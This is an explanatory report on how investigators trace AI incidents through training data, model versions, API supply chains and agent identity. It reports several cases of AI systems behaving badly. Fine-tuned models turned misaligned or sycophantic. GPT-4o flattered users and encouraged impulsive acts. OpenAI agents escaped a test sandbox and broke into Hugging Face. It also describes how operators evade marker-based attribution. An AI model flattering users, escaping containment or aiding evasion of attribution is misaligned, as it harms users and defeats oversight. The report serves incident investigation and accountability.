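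Their newer method needs only the faulty model. They collect pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt and estimate, for each feature, how much less probable the bad answer would become if the feature's activity were average. They then use steering to test the features with the highest estimates. They tried this on two deliberately selected research models. One had learned to give false health information and had become more broadly misaligned, and the other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

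The same feature ranked highest in both cases, and it seemed to represent provocative, over-the-top language. Strengthening it in a model without the fault increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Searching the training data for false health claims would probably not reveal that the two faults shared this feature.

Steering provides evidence about how a feature affects an answer, but it doesn't identify the data that created or strengthened the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists attributing a feature to the fine-tuning itself as an open difficulty. Comparing models is also harder when the new one has a different architecture. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this by reserving some features for each model and others for both. Anthropic cautions that one such comparison can produce thousands of features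 unique to one model, so someone still has to work out which ones matter.

### Retraining without the suspected data

The direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected data. It is usually the most expensive test, although investigators can save money by starting from the last checkpoint before the suspected training stage. If the suspected data is in the pretraining data, they have to repeat nearly all of the training, which is rarely practical for the largest models.

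Goodfire searched the whole DPO dataset for the source of the fault in OLMo 2. Its researchers first averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between answers that complied with harmful requests and answers that refused. They then ranked all the DPO pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched this average. In the top pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for using a language model as a judge.

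Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the DPO stage cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, more than with either of the other two rankings. Swapping the "accepted" and "rejected" labels on the same pairs cut it by 78% but slightly reduced maths performance. Twenty language models had generated the data, and leaving out the data from the four worst cut the rate by 84%.

Goodfire showed that removing the 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers, but more than a third of those answers remained, so the pairs were not the whole cause. The label swap supports part of the explanation, that mislabelled pairs taught the model to comply. It is less clear why a word limit should matter. Many of the top pairs contained detailed instructions on tone and format, so the model may have learned to associate such instructions with compliance, but the retraining did not test this separately.

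A removal test can also fail to remove what the model learned. Sindlinger and colleagues filtered out the sentences supporting roughly 660 facts that a model had learned from Wikipedia, then retrained it, and it still got about 400 of them right. The filters may have missed some wordings, and a model can guess some facts from general patterns. Removing sentences can also change the model's other answers. Without sentences about Warsaw, a model could correctly name Prague as the Czech capital because Warsaw was no longer a likely wrong answer. An investigator who saw only that improvement might conclude that the Warsaw sentences had been faulty.

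### GPT-4o and changes that looked harmless alone

These tests are hardest to apply when no single change caused the failure. After OpenAI's April 2025 update, GPT-4o in ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company normally tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others.

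One of the changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users may also prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

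The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the sycophancy, because the earlier version gave more balanced answers. But it reversed all the training changes at once, so it can't show which of them were responsible. OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" that changes which had looked beneficial individually "may have played a part" when combined. It published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs-up reward, so there isn't even a measured correlation between any individual change and the sycophancy. Ezell and colleagues observe that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

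Testing the explanation would mean training a separate model for each combination of changes, not just removing one change. The three named changes alone make eight combinations, from none to all three. The remedies OpenAI announced don't depend on whether the explanation is right. The company added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good.

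## How frequent updates obscure a cause

Replays and checkpoint comparisons need an old version that still runs, and developers replace versions quickly. Suppose the heater company had built its assistant on "chat-latest", a name in OpenAI's API that always points to the newest ChatGPT model, and a customer got a shock on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to chat-latest on 7 October and 24 November, so investigators who replayed the conversation on 1 December would be testing a model two updates newer than the one that gave the advice. If the newer model answered safely, they couldn't tell whether an update had removed a fault or the original answer had been a rare error.

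### What a version name fixes

Developers also offer snapshots, which are versions whose weights don't change. OpenAI often puts a date in a snapshot's name, as in "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic's names are easier to misread. "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, a name that points to the latest snapshot of that version. "claude-sonnet-4-6" has the same form, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that it refers to a single snapshot, because Anthropic changed its naming rule between the two releases.

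Even a snapshot's name fixes little besides the weights:

| What can change | Example | Does a snapshot's name fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI changed the model behind "chat-latest" five times between 5 May and 24 November 2026 | Yes |
| System prompt | Anthropic limited the length of Claude Code's replies on 16 April 2026 | No |
| Safety filters | Anthropic lists its safety classifiers among the parts that can change under a fixed name | No |
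| Routing | Anthropic's load-balancing change of 29 August 2025 sent more requests to the wrong servers | No |
| Serving code | OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 25 September 2026, three days after their release | No |

Anthropic tells customers that if a stable snapshot starts behaving differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. After the image fix, OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, since results from a few days earlier might no longer describe the product.

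Outsiders mostly have to take version names on trust. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored the public documentation and APIs of nine developers. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. None let outsiders verify that the model they were using was the one tested in the developer's published safety evaluations. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence afterwards.

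Chatbot users know even less about which version they are using. None of the seven developers that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 28 May 2026 and kept the name, so even if a user reported the model's name correctly, investigators would still have at least two possible versions to consider.

### How long a version lasts

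OpenAI released eight flagship models through its API between August 2025 and November 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, about one every 67 days. Older models remain available for a while. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, while previews may get only two weeks. It may retire any of them faster if safety or legal compliance requires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*.

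| Model | Snapshot date | Shutdown date | Notice | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months | 17 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 2 months | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |

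A 24-month investigation, the upper end of the NTSB's target, would outlast every model in this table, even if the incident happened on the day of the snapshot.

A retired model sometimes remains available from another provider. Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Haiku on its own API in April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days. Replaying an incident there would use the right model, but the filters and serving code might differ. OpenAI may also sell some developers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown.

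### Bisection

If the old versions still run, investigators can use bisection to search for the change that introduced a fault. Suppose the heater assistant was safe in version 0 and dangerous in version 16, with one change between consecutive versions. Investigators first test version 8. If it is dangerous, one of the first eight changes introduced the fault, and if it is safe, one of the last eight did. They then test the middle version of that half, and keep halving until one change remains. Sixteen changes take four rounds, and a thousand take about ten.

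Each round compares failure rates, so one unlucky result sends the search into the wrong half. The replay numbers given earlier were based on an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the first change caused the fault, all four versions tested will contain it, and investigators have only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of detecting it in all four. For failure rates of 2% and 0.5%, running about 2,000 replays per version instead of 860 would raise the chance of detection to 99% per round and to about 96% across all four rounds.

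Bisection also assumes that a single change caused the failure. If it takes two changes together to cause it, there are 120 possible pairs among the sixteen (16 × 15 ÷ 2). Suppose the pair is change 3 and change 11. Investigators who test the first eight changes alone, then the last eight alone, will see no failure in either test and won't know which half to search next.

They do better with successive versions, which keep all the earlier changes. The search then ends at change 11, when the failure first appears. Undoing change 11 would stop the failure, but investigators could easily miss the contribution of change 3. To find it, they can add change 11 to earlier versions and search again. The two searches take about eight rounds altogether, far fewer than testing every pair. But the second search requires combinations that the developer never released. If the changes were made during training,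 as in the GPT-4o sycophancy case, each combination needs its own training run.

Bisection can also identify the wrong change. For Anthropic's compiler fault, it would have pointed to the removal of the workaround, which only exposed the fault. Reversed changes can mislead investigators too. Someone who happened to test Claude Code in the April 2026 gap between its faults would have found it working normally and concluded that the problems had started later.

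### Detecting a change from outside

Bisection needs the developer's list of changes. Outsiders first have to establish that anything changed at all, which they do by comparing outputs.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew attention to the problem by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. But OpenAI had publicly identified these as different versions, and a fixed set of questions can easily miss changes in other behaviour.

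Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole answers with a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It doesn't require anyone to decide which answers are correct:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and a maximum answer length, such as 50 tokens.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a reference, which can be the published weights or the same API at an earlier date. Collect the same number from the API under test.
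3. Score how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token.
4. Average these scores for pairs within the reference set, for pairs within the API set, and for pairs with one answer from each.
5. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
6. Shuffle the answers between the two sets at random, recalculate, and repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the original, conclude that the two sources differ.

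In symbols, with *x* for reference answers, *y* for API answers and *k* for the similarity score, step 5 is:

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

If two reference answers share 12 tokens on average, two API answers share 14, and a mixed pair shares 10, the result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sets came from the same model with the same settings, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

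With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting models that the researchers had watermarked or quantised (stored with less precise weights to save memory). In summer 2024 they ran it on 31 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) serving Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the published weights.

Later audits have covered more providers and also shown weaknesses in the test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that its detection rate for quantised versions of smaller models was usually below 20%. They also warn that a dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

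Continuous monitoring requires a cheaper method. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the API's reported probabilities for the first token of the reply. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 per endpoint a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for MMD. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, reported such probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore looked for prompts for which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the model can switch which of the two it outputs, so the change can be detected from the text alone.

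Two other audits looked for substituted models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for differences in temperature, default prompts and other settings between honest providers, which also change the output. Its test first adjusts for a shift that affects all the answers, then counts the answers that still look improbable for the claimed model.

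| Audit | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 189 endpoints at 10 providers, hourly for over four months | 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | 53 endpoints, daily for 23 days | 8 lasting changes |
| *Real Money, Fake Models* | 24 endpoints | 11 failed the identity check, and 3 more deviated substantially |
| *API-TAIL*, honest providers | 26 endpoints, 200 requests per audit | False alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of any endpoint |
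| *API-TAIL*, simulated substitution of 10% of answers | 16 settings, 200 requests per audit | At least a 69% chance of detection in 13 settings |

The first two rows count signals of changes, few of which have been confirmed. A host's public change log corroborated one of the eight changes in 2026, a switch from one Mistral model to another. There was no independent record of the 37 in 2025, and the two providers that answered the researchers' questions declined to give details. None of the 37 was at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open-weight models, so hosts can also alter models whose weights are public.

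The *API-TAIL* results make the earlier detection rates look optimistic for this purpose. When its developers set the alarm threshold high enough to tolerate honest differences in settings, neither an adapted MMD test nor the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ever detected 10% substitution. The company behind *API-TAIL* has an interest in its method outperforming rivals, but the underlying problem is real. *API-TAIL* also completely missed one substitute under conditions that imitate ordinary use. It requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT models.

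These methods would struggle to detect the faults described earlier. For most of August 2025, Anthropic's misrouting affected a far smaller share of requests than the substitutions in these tests. A test that detects a change cannot show whether the cause is new weights, a new system prompt or a server problem, and it may not show whether the change matters to users. Finding that out requires testing the behaviour in question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the two tests.

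Developers are also removing controls that the cheaper tests rely on. Users of GPT-6 Astra cannot set the temperature or see token probabilities, and Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026.

### Agreeing changes in advance

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the maker of a medical device, including one that uses AI, to agree future changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a "predetermined change control plan". Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application. Significant changes outside the plan normally still need one.

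For software that detects strokes on brain scans, the plan can state how many strokes a retrained version must catch on a given set of scans before release. If the software later misses a stroke, investigators have a list of permitted changes and can ask for the test results for each change.

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so no single test can cover everything it might do. Developers could still agree in advance how to respond to different kinds of change. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or system prompt would require a log entry within a fixed time. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative, and developers could tune a model to pass the chosen tests while its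 behaviour changed in other ways. The component trigger is the most useful for tracing faults because it applies even when nobody has noticed a change in behaviour.

Deployers can do something similar themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes "compatibility gates", automatic tests that block a model update if it fails the deployer's safety and performance standards. The heater company's tests could include questions about opening the casing. A gate works only if the developer keeps the old version available while the company tests the new one. It also can't block changes to servers or filters that the developer controls.

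### Logs, archives and staged release

Public change logs are the easiest remedy. Eight of the nine developers in *Silent Updates* publish release notes, but these cover launches and prices much better than changes in behaviour, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety. Developers can fairly object to full disclosure because a precise description of a filter's weakness could help attackers before every system has the fix. They could instead publish which component changed and when immediately, and give investigators the details in confidence. Even this limited disclosure would give investigators a list of changes from which to start a bisection.

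Archiving costs more, though less than keeping every model in service, because storing weights takes disk space while serving them to the public uses expensive chips. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones but has committed to preserving their weights for the long term. A developer could keep a retired model offline and start it only for an investigation. The archive would also need the serving code, filters and prompts to reproduce faults in those layers. The hosting company Replicate's service is evidence that much of this is practical, since it identifies each deployment by a fingerprint of its contents and keeps old ones callable. Each archived copy of a closed model could be stolen, however, and an old version may lack later protections. Giving investigators access in a closed environment would be safer than giving the public access.

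Staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first. The old version runs at the same time, so a developer can compare the two under the same conditions. The comparison is slow for rare failures when few conversations reach the new version. Suppose the heater assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day and 1% of them, or 100, go to the new version. By the earlier formula, detecting a rise in dangerous answers from 0.05% to 0.2% takes about 8,700 conversations with each version, which the new version would need nearly three months to reach. A service with a million conversations a day would need less than one day at the same 1% share. During the trial, the developer also has to record which version each user received, or a later investigator could replay the wrong one.

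A developer that knows of a dangerous flaw should not hold back an urgent security patch for three months or leave 99% of users exposed. It can release the patch to everyone at once, record the time, and preserve the evidence by keeping the faulty version offline for investigators.

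## How API access divides the evidence

A preserved model version is of little use to investigators unless they can also find out what input the model received and what happened next. When a company uses a model through an API, several organisations handle each request, and none has the full record.

### One request and its records

Suppose the heater company reaches its model through a router, a service that passes each request to whichever host is cheapest or least busy. A customer asks whether it is safe to open the casing while the heater is plugged in. The company's software adds its system prompt, the earlier messages and an extract from the manual, and sends everything to the router. The router picks the developer as host and forwards the text, perhaps under the router's own account. The developer's servers run their filters and the model. The answer returns by the same route, and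 the company's software may shorten or reformat it before the customer sees it.

The customer opens the casing and gets a shock. The developer's log shows an ordinary conversation about a heater.

| Party | What it sees | What it usually keeps | What it may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The question, the displayed answer and the injury | Screenshots or a chat history | Nearly anything |
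| Heater company | The text it sent and received, its own code and tools, and complaints | Whatever it chose to log | Personal data only as privacy law allows |
| Router | The text in transit, the chosen host, times and prices | Billing and routing records, and in some services the text | What its contracts with both sides allow |
| Developer | The text that arrived, its filters' decisions, the model version and the server | The text for about a month, unless the contract says otherwise | Customer content for limited purposes, and technical secrets if it chooses |

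In a 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement, for example, those limited purposes are providing the service, complying with the law, enforcing OpenAI's policies and preventing abuse. If a cloud company runs the model on its own machines, the developer may never receive the text.

A company can draw the wrong conclusion even from a complete log. If the heater company's code dropped the manual's safety page, the developer would see an extract that looked complete. The heater company could easily spot the missing page, but it couldn't see whether one of the developer's filters had also failed. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a company using a model through an API typically has no access to the supplier's logs.

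Investigators also have to match the different parties' records, which is easier if every party stores a common request number. Without one, investigators have to search by time and wording, which is hard if the router's clock differs from the developer's or the heater company rewrote the answer.

### Where tracing fails

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) borrows the term "accountability horizon" from Cobbe and colleagues to describe how little a company can see beyond the firms it has contracts with. The heater company has a contract with the router but may not know which host answered. The developer may know only that the request came from the router.

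The heater company can still remove the technician instruction to find out how much of the dangerous advice comes from its own prompt. The rest is harder to explain. The company can test whether the router matters by sending the same text directly to the developer's API, but it can't switch off the developer's filters or examine the weights. The developer could do both, but it has no reason to start until somebody reports the injury.

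Each company can also blame the other without saying anything false. The developer can point out that the model followed the heater company's instruction, and the heater company can reply that a safe model would have warned the customer anyway. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the company at the end of the chain may not know about a risk. Suppliers keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when their components interact. The third reason fits the heater case best, since the instruction might have been harmless with a more cautious model.

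Hiring software has the same problem, and the applicant usually has the least evidence. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that even applicants who know AI screened them don't learn which factors it used or what score they needed. It recommends contracts that specify who fixes bias from the training data and who fixes bias from the employer's configuration. Such contracts would prevent some arguments about who pays for the repair, but someone would still have to work out where the bias came from.

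Harm can also be spread across so many companies that nobody recognises a pattern. Suppose 300 companies use the same model and each receives one complaint about dangerous electrical advice. Each company could reasonably treat its complaint as a rare error. The developer is the only party that might be able to search all 300 accounts, but it has received no complaints.

Malicious operators can divide the evidence further by using models from several developers. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, cite a lone attacker who used both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Each developer would normally have logs only of the requests to its own model.

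### What companies must tell each other

EU law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to give some information to companies that build on those models, mostly before anything goes wrong. Under *Article 53* of the AI Act, developers must provide enough documentation for these companies to understand what the model can and can't do. The minimum list in *Annex XII* covers matters such as permitted uses, input formats, software versions and the origin of the training data, but doesn't mention logs or incidents.

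Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional, though they may protect trade secrets. If the heater company asked whether the model tends to approve dangerous repairs, the developer would probably have to answer, because that is a limitation relevant to the product. A request for the log of one customer's conversation fits the wording much less well.

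Information also has to get back to the developer. Signatories with the most capable models commit to telling downstream companies about any direct channel they have for reporting serious incidents. If the companies used that channel, the 300 scattered complaints could be brought together.

Stronger duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools, but probably not to a heater assistant. The European Commission's *Article 25* contains the text as amended in July 2026:

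| Situation | What the supplier must provide |
|---|---|
| Another company takes over responsibility for a system by rebranding it, substantially modifying it or giving it a high-risk purpose | Necessary information and help, including, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing |
| A company builds a supplier's model or tool into a high-risk system | The information, technical access and help set out in a written agreement |

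In the first situation, the original supplier has no obligations if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, so companies still have time to write these agreements.

The written agreements work best when the chain is short. Schnurr points out that a company can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify, and that an agent may call a search engine whose owner doesn't know it is being used in a hiring system. He proposes that each company get information from its direct supplier, which would in turn ask its own. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, but the practical problem he describes is real.

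Passing requests from one company to the next is sensible for routine documentation but too slow for evidence. If three companies each took 14 days to answer, the last reply would arrive after 42 days, and a log kept for 30 days would already be gone. An investigator should therefore immediately ask every known party to preserve its records, and work out later who owes whom an explanation.

The Act also requires the company responsible for a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident, but it does not separately require suppliers to help. Schnurr concludes that suppliers must help only as far as Article 25(4), the rule on written agreements, requires. Those agreements should therefore cover access to logs and a named contact for emergencies.

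Standard API contracts state the customer's duties to the developer more explicitly than the developer's duties to the customer. An archived version of Anthropic's commercial terms requires customers to answer the company's reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service, to support compliance with its usage policy. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, for schools, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and forbid reverse engineering. A school investigating a bad answer might reasonably wonder whether that ban covers probing the model's hidden filters. None of these clauses gives the customer a right to see the developer's logs.

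Contracts can also give companies a financial interest in the diagnosis. Under the May 2026 version of its commercial terms, Anthropic (2026) can require a customer to cover claims related to data the customer supplied or to uses that broke Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) protect API customers against intellectual-property claims over the model's output, with exceptions, but that clause wouldn't cover a claim over an electric shock. A company that could save money by finding the fault in someone else's text shouldn't be the only one to examine that text.

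### Finding the operator of an agent

A customer injured by a heater at least knows which company to complain to. When an AI agent attacks a website or harasses someone, the victim may see only network traffic, messages and a few account names. The developer may have the agent's instructions and the operator's account details but not know which of its many sessions caused the harm.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected a break-in by AI agents. The agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from an internal test, so the incident did not arise from public use. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* reports that OpenAI discovered this internally and then contacted Hugging Face, which was already investigating. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026),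 the public learned who was responsible five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends requiring more reliable ways to attribute agents.

Chocron and colleagues propose one that uses the developer's existing logs:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a marker where the agent will read it. This could be an invented reference code in a message.
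2. It notes when the agent read the marker, and sends the marker and a narrow time window to each participating developer.
3. Each developer searches the requests it received in that window.
4. Staff review any matching accounts. They can warn or suspend the operator, or identify it in response to a legal demand.

An exact code works well with a careless but honest operator. In the conversation and hacking tests, the developer's search recovered every code that reached the model, though ordinary software that summarises web pages sometimes removed codes on the way. A malicious operator can deliberately reword everything the agent reads. For such cases, the researchers use combinations of less obvious properties, such as a caller's mood and topic. They planted five per session and counted a match when a classifier found at least three in a conversation, or four in the other settings:

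| Setting | Marked sessions found | After general rewording | After rewording aimed at the possible markers | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

A false-match rate of 1.5% is a bigger problem than it looks, because if 10,000 conversations are active in the time window, about 150 innocent ones end up on the list. With nine planted properties and a stricter threshold, the rate fell to 0.2%, or about 20 conversations, but the search then found only 79% of the marked ones. A second round with fresh markers should shorten the list. No developer should suspend an account on one match alone, and Chocron and colleagues also call for a review before any action. The conversations were synthetic, so error rates in real traffic could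 differ.

Evasion has a drawback for the operator, because the rewording can remove information the agent needs. In a separate conversation test with nine markers, targeted rewording removed about 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. Such losses would hinder a scammer who needs to remember a victim's bank, but perhaps not someone sending simple abuse.

The search stays inside the developer's systems, so the police can't browse unrelated conversations. It works only if the developer has kept searchable logs, which conflicts with zero-retention contracts. The authority must also be able to put something in the agent's path. If the agent has already finished, investigators can only search for a distinctive passage that it happened to read.

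### Giving agents an identity

Agents could also identify themselves from the start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends unique identifiers, with credentials that expire and can't be transferred by the agent. Developers would announce material changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, so the agent's credentials could be rechecked.

Parts of the technology exist. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that, as of October, the World Wide Web Consortium had a general format for verifiable credentials, the US standards agency NIST had started work on agent identity, and companies were increasingly issuing identifiers in their own incompatible formats.

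The most concrete proposal for web traffic is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a September 2026 draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force. Under the draft, an agent's provider would publish a cryptographic key at a web address. The agent would sign its requests with the matching private key and include the address, so a website could fetch the published key and check the signature.

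A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the message, not who operates the agent, whether the operator is honest or whether anyone authorised the request. The minimum signature may cover only the website's name, not the page or the content sent. Anyone who observed the request could then reuse the signature on a different request to the same site until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. To prove that an agent sent a particular harmful request, investigators need a signature that covers the page, the action and the content, all of which the draft leaves optional.

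Signing is optional too, and an operator can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major say they designed the system for honest clients. Signing is still useful for accidents, where the operator has no wish to hide. If the signature identifies the company that provides the agent, the victim knows whom to contact, and a marker search can then find the account.

More detailed identifiers would help investigators answer more questions but reveal more about people. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes an identity card that links an agent's developer, code, operator and setting. If every website could read a permanent card, websites could combine their records of everything one person's agent did. Compulsory registration could also keep small developers off parts of the web.

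China's agent-identity system tries to reduce the privacy problem by dividing the records that link an agent to a person between two bodies. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Ministry of Public Security holds the record matching a person's real identity to a reference number, while a second body, SIC, holds the record matching that number to the agent. Naming the person behind an agent requires both records. This protects people from a leak at either body alone, but much less from a government that can obtain both records. Registration is voluntary. Sub-agents that share their parent's key also produce identical signatures, so investigators could trace an action to the group sharing the key but not to the agent that took it.

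Once investigators reach the operator, they can examine the agent's files. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) studied OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. Investigators can often use its session records to follow an action from the user's request through the model's reasoning to the tool call. They can then classify the action as directly instructed, inferred from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent, or indeterminate. The last category is needed because files may have changed since the incident and a model can respond differently to the same input.

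### Open-weight models

Investigators can test an open-weight model freely but may have no record of the incident. They can download the weights, run thousands of replays and examine the internal features without the developer's permission, and the developer can't retire their copy. If the heater company had used such a model, it could have separated the effects of its prompt, filters and serving software by changing each in turn.

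When people download a model's weights, the developer has no log of what they do with them. If a hosting company serves the model, its logs can replace the developer's, and the marker search proposed by Chocron and colleagues works on them too. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, the only full record is on those machines. An honest operator can hand over that record without asking a supplier, but a criminal can wipe the disk, possibly destroying the only copy of the conversation.

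Investigators also have to confirm that they are testing the right model, because the operator or a hosting company may have altered the weights. If investigators obtain the operator's files, they can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights with that of the published version. If the fingerprints don't match, the files differ, but investigators still have to determine whether the difference caused the harm. If they have only the agent's messages, they may not even be able to identify the model family.

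EU law requires less of open-weight developers before an incident. Article 53 exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the documentation duties if the weights, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The rule on written agreements for high-risk systems still covers open general-purpose models. But a company that downloads the weights usually has no individual agreement with the developer, and under Schnurr's proposal a supplier without a direct contract for the system would have no duty to help.

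## How shared models and components spread a fault

The airbag maker Takata supplied 19 vehicle manufacturers. The propellant in many of its inflators breaks down after years of heat and humidity, and the inflator can then explode and throw metal at the people in the car. According to NHTSA, these explosions have killed 28 people in the United States and allegedly injured at least 400. Manufacturers have recalled about 67 million of the airbags.

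In April 2013 Takata reported a defect in certain passenger airbag inflators whose propellant came from its plant in Moses Lake, Washington, between 13 April 2000 and 11 September 2002. Because parts and vehicles were numbered, carmakers could use the plant and dates to work out which vehicles had those inflators.

The Takata airbag recalls grew to include inflators that had not yet shown a fault. The *Defect Information Report for Driver and Passenger Side Airbag Inflators* (2020), filed by Takata's successor, TK Global, estimated that 1% of about 10 million inflators had the defect. NHTSA had concluded that all inflators of that type would eventually degrade enough to become dangerous. A few manufacturers fitted new copies of the same Takata part as a stopgap, so those cars needed a second repair. Similarly, a company that replaces a faulty AI model with another built on the same base model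 could have to replace it again.

A comparable list for AI would have to lead from a faulty model or component to every product and every later model that the fault could have reached. Each route needs a different kind of entry:

| Route | What the list would have to record | What would point to this route |
|---|---|---|
| Many products use one model | The snapshot behind each product, with dates | The model fails even without the products' own prompts and code |
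| Developers fine-tune new models from an old one | Each model's parent | The parent and its other descendants fail in the same way |
| Several models learn from the same data | The datasets, with versions and sources | Separately trained models make the same odd error, and retraining without the data reduces it |
| One model learns from another's outputs | The model that generated each dataset | The generating model has the same trait, and data from a model without the trait doesn't pass it on |
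| Products run on the same software | The name and version of every package | Unrelated models fail on that software, and the same weights work on other software |

### One model, many products and descendants

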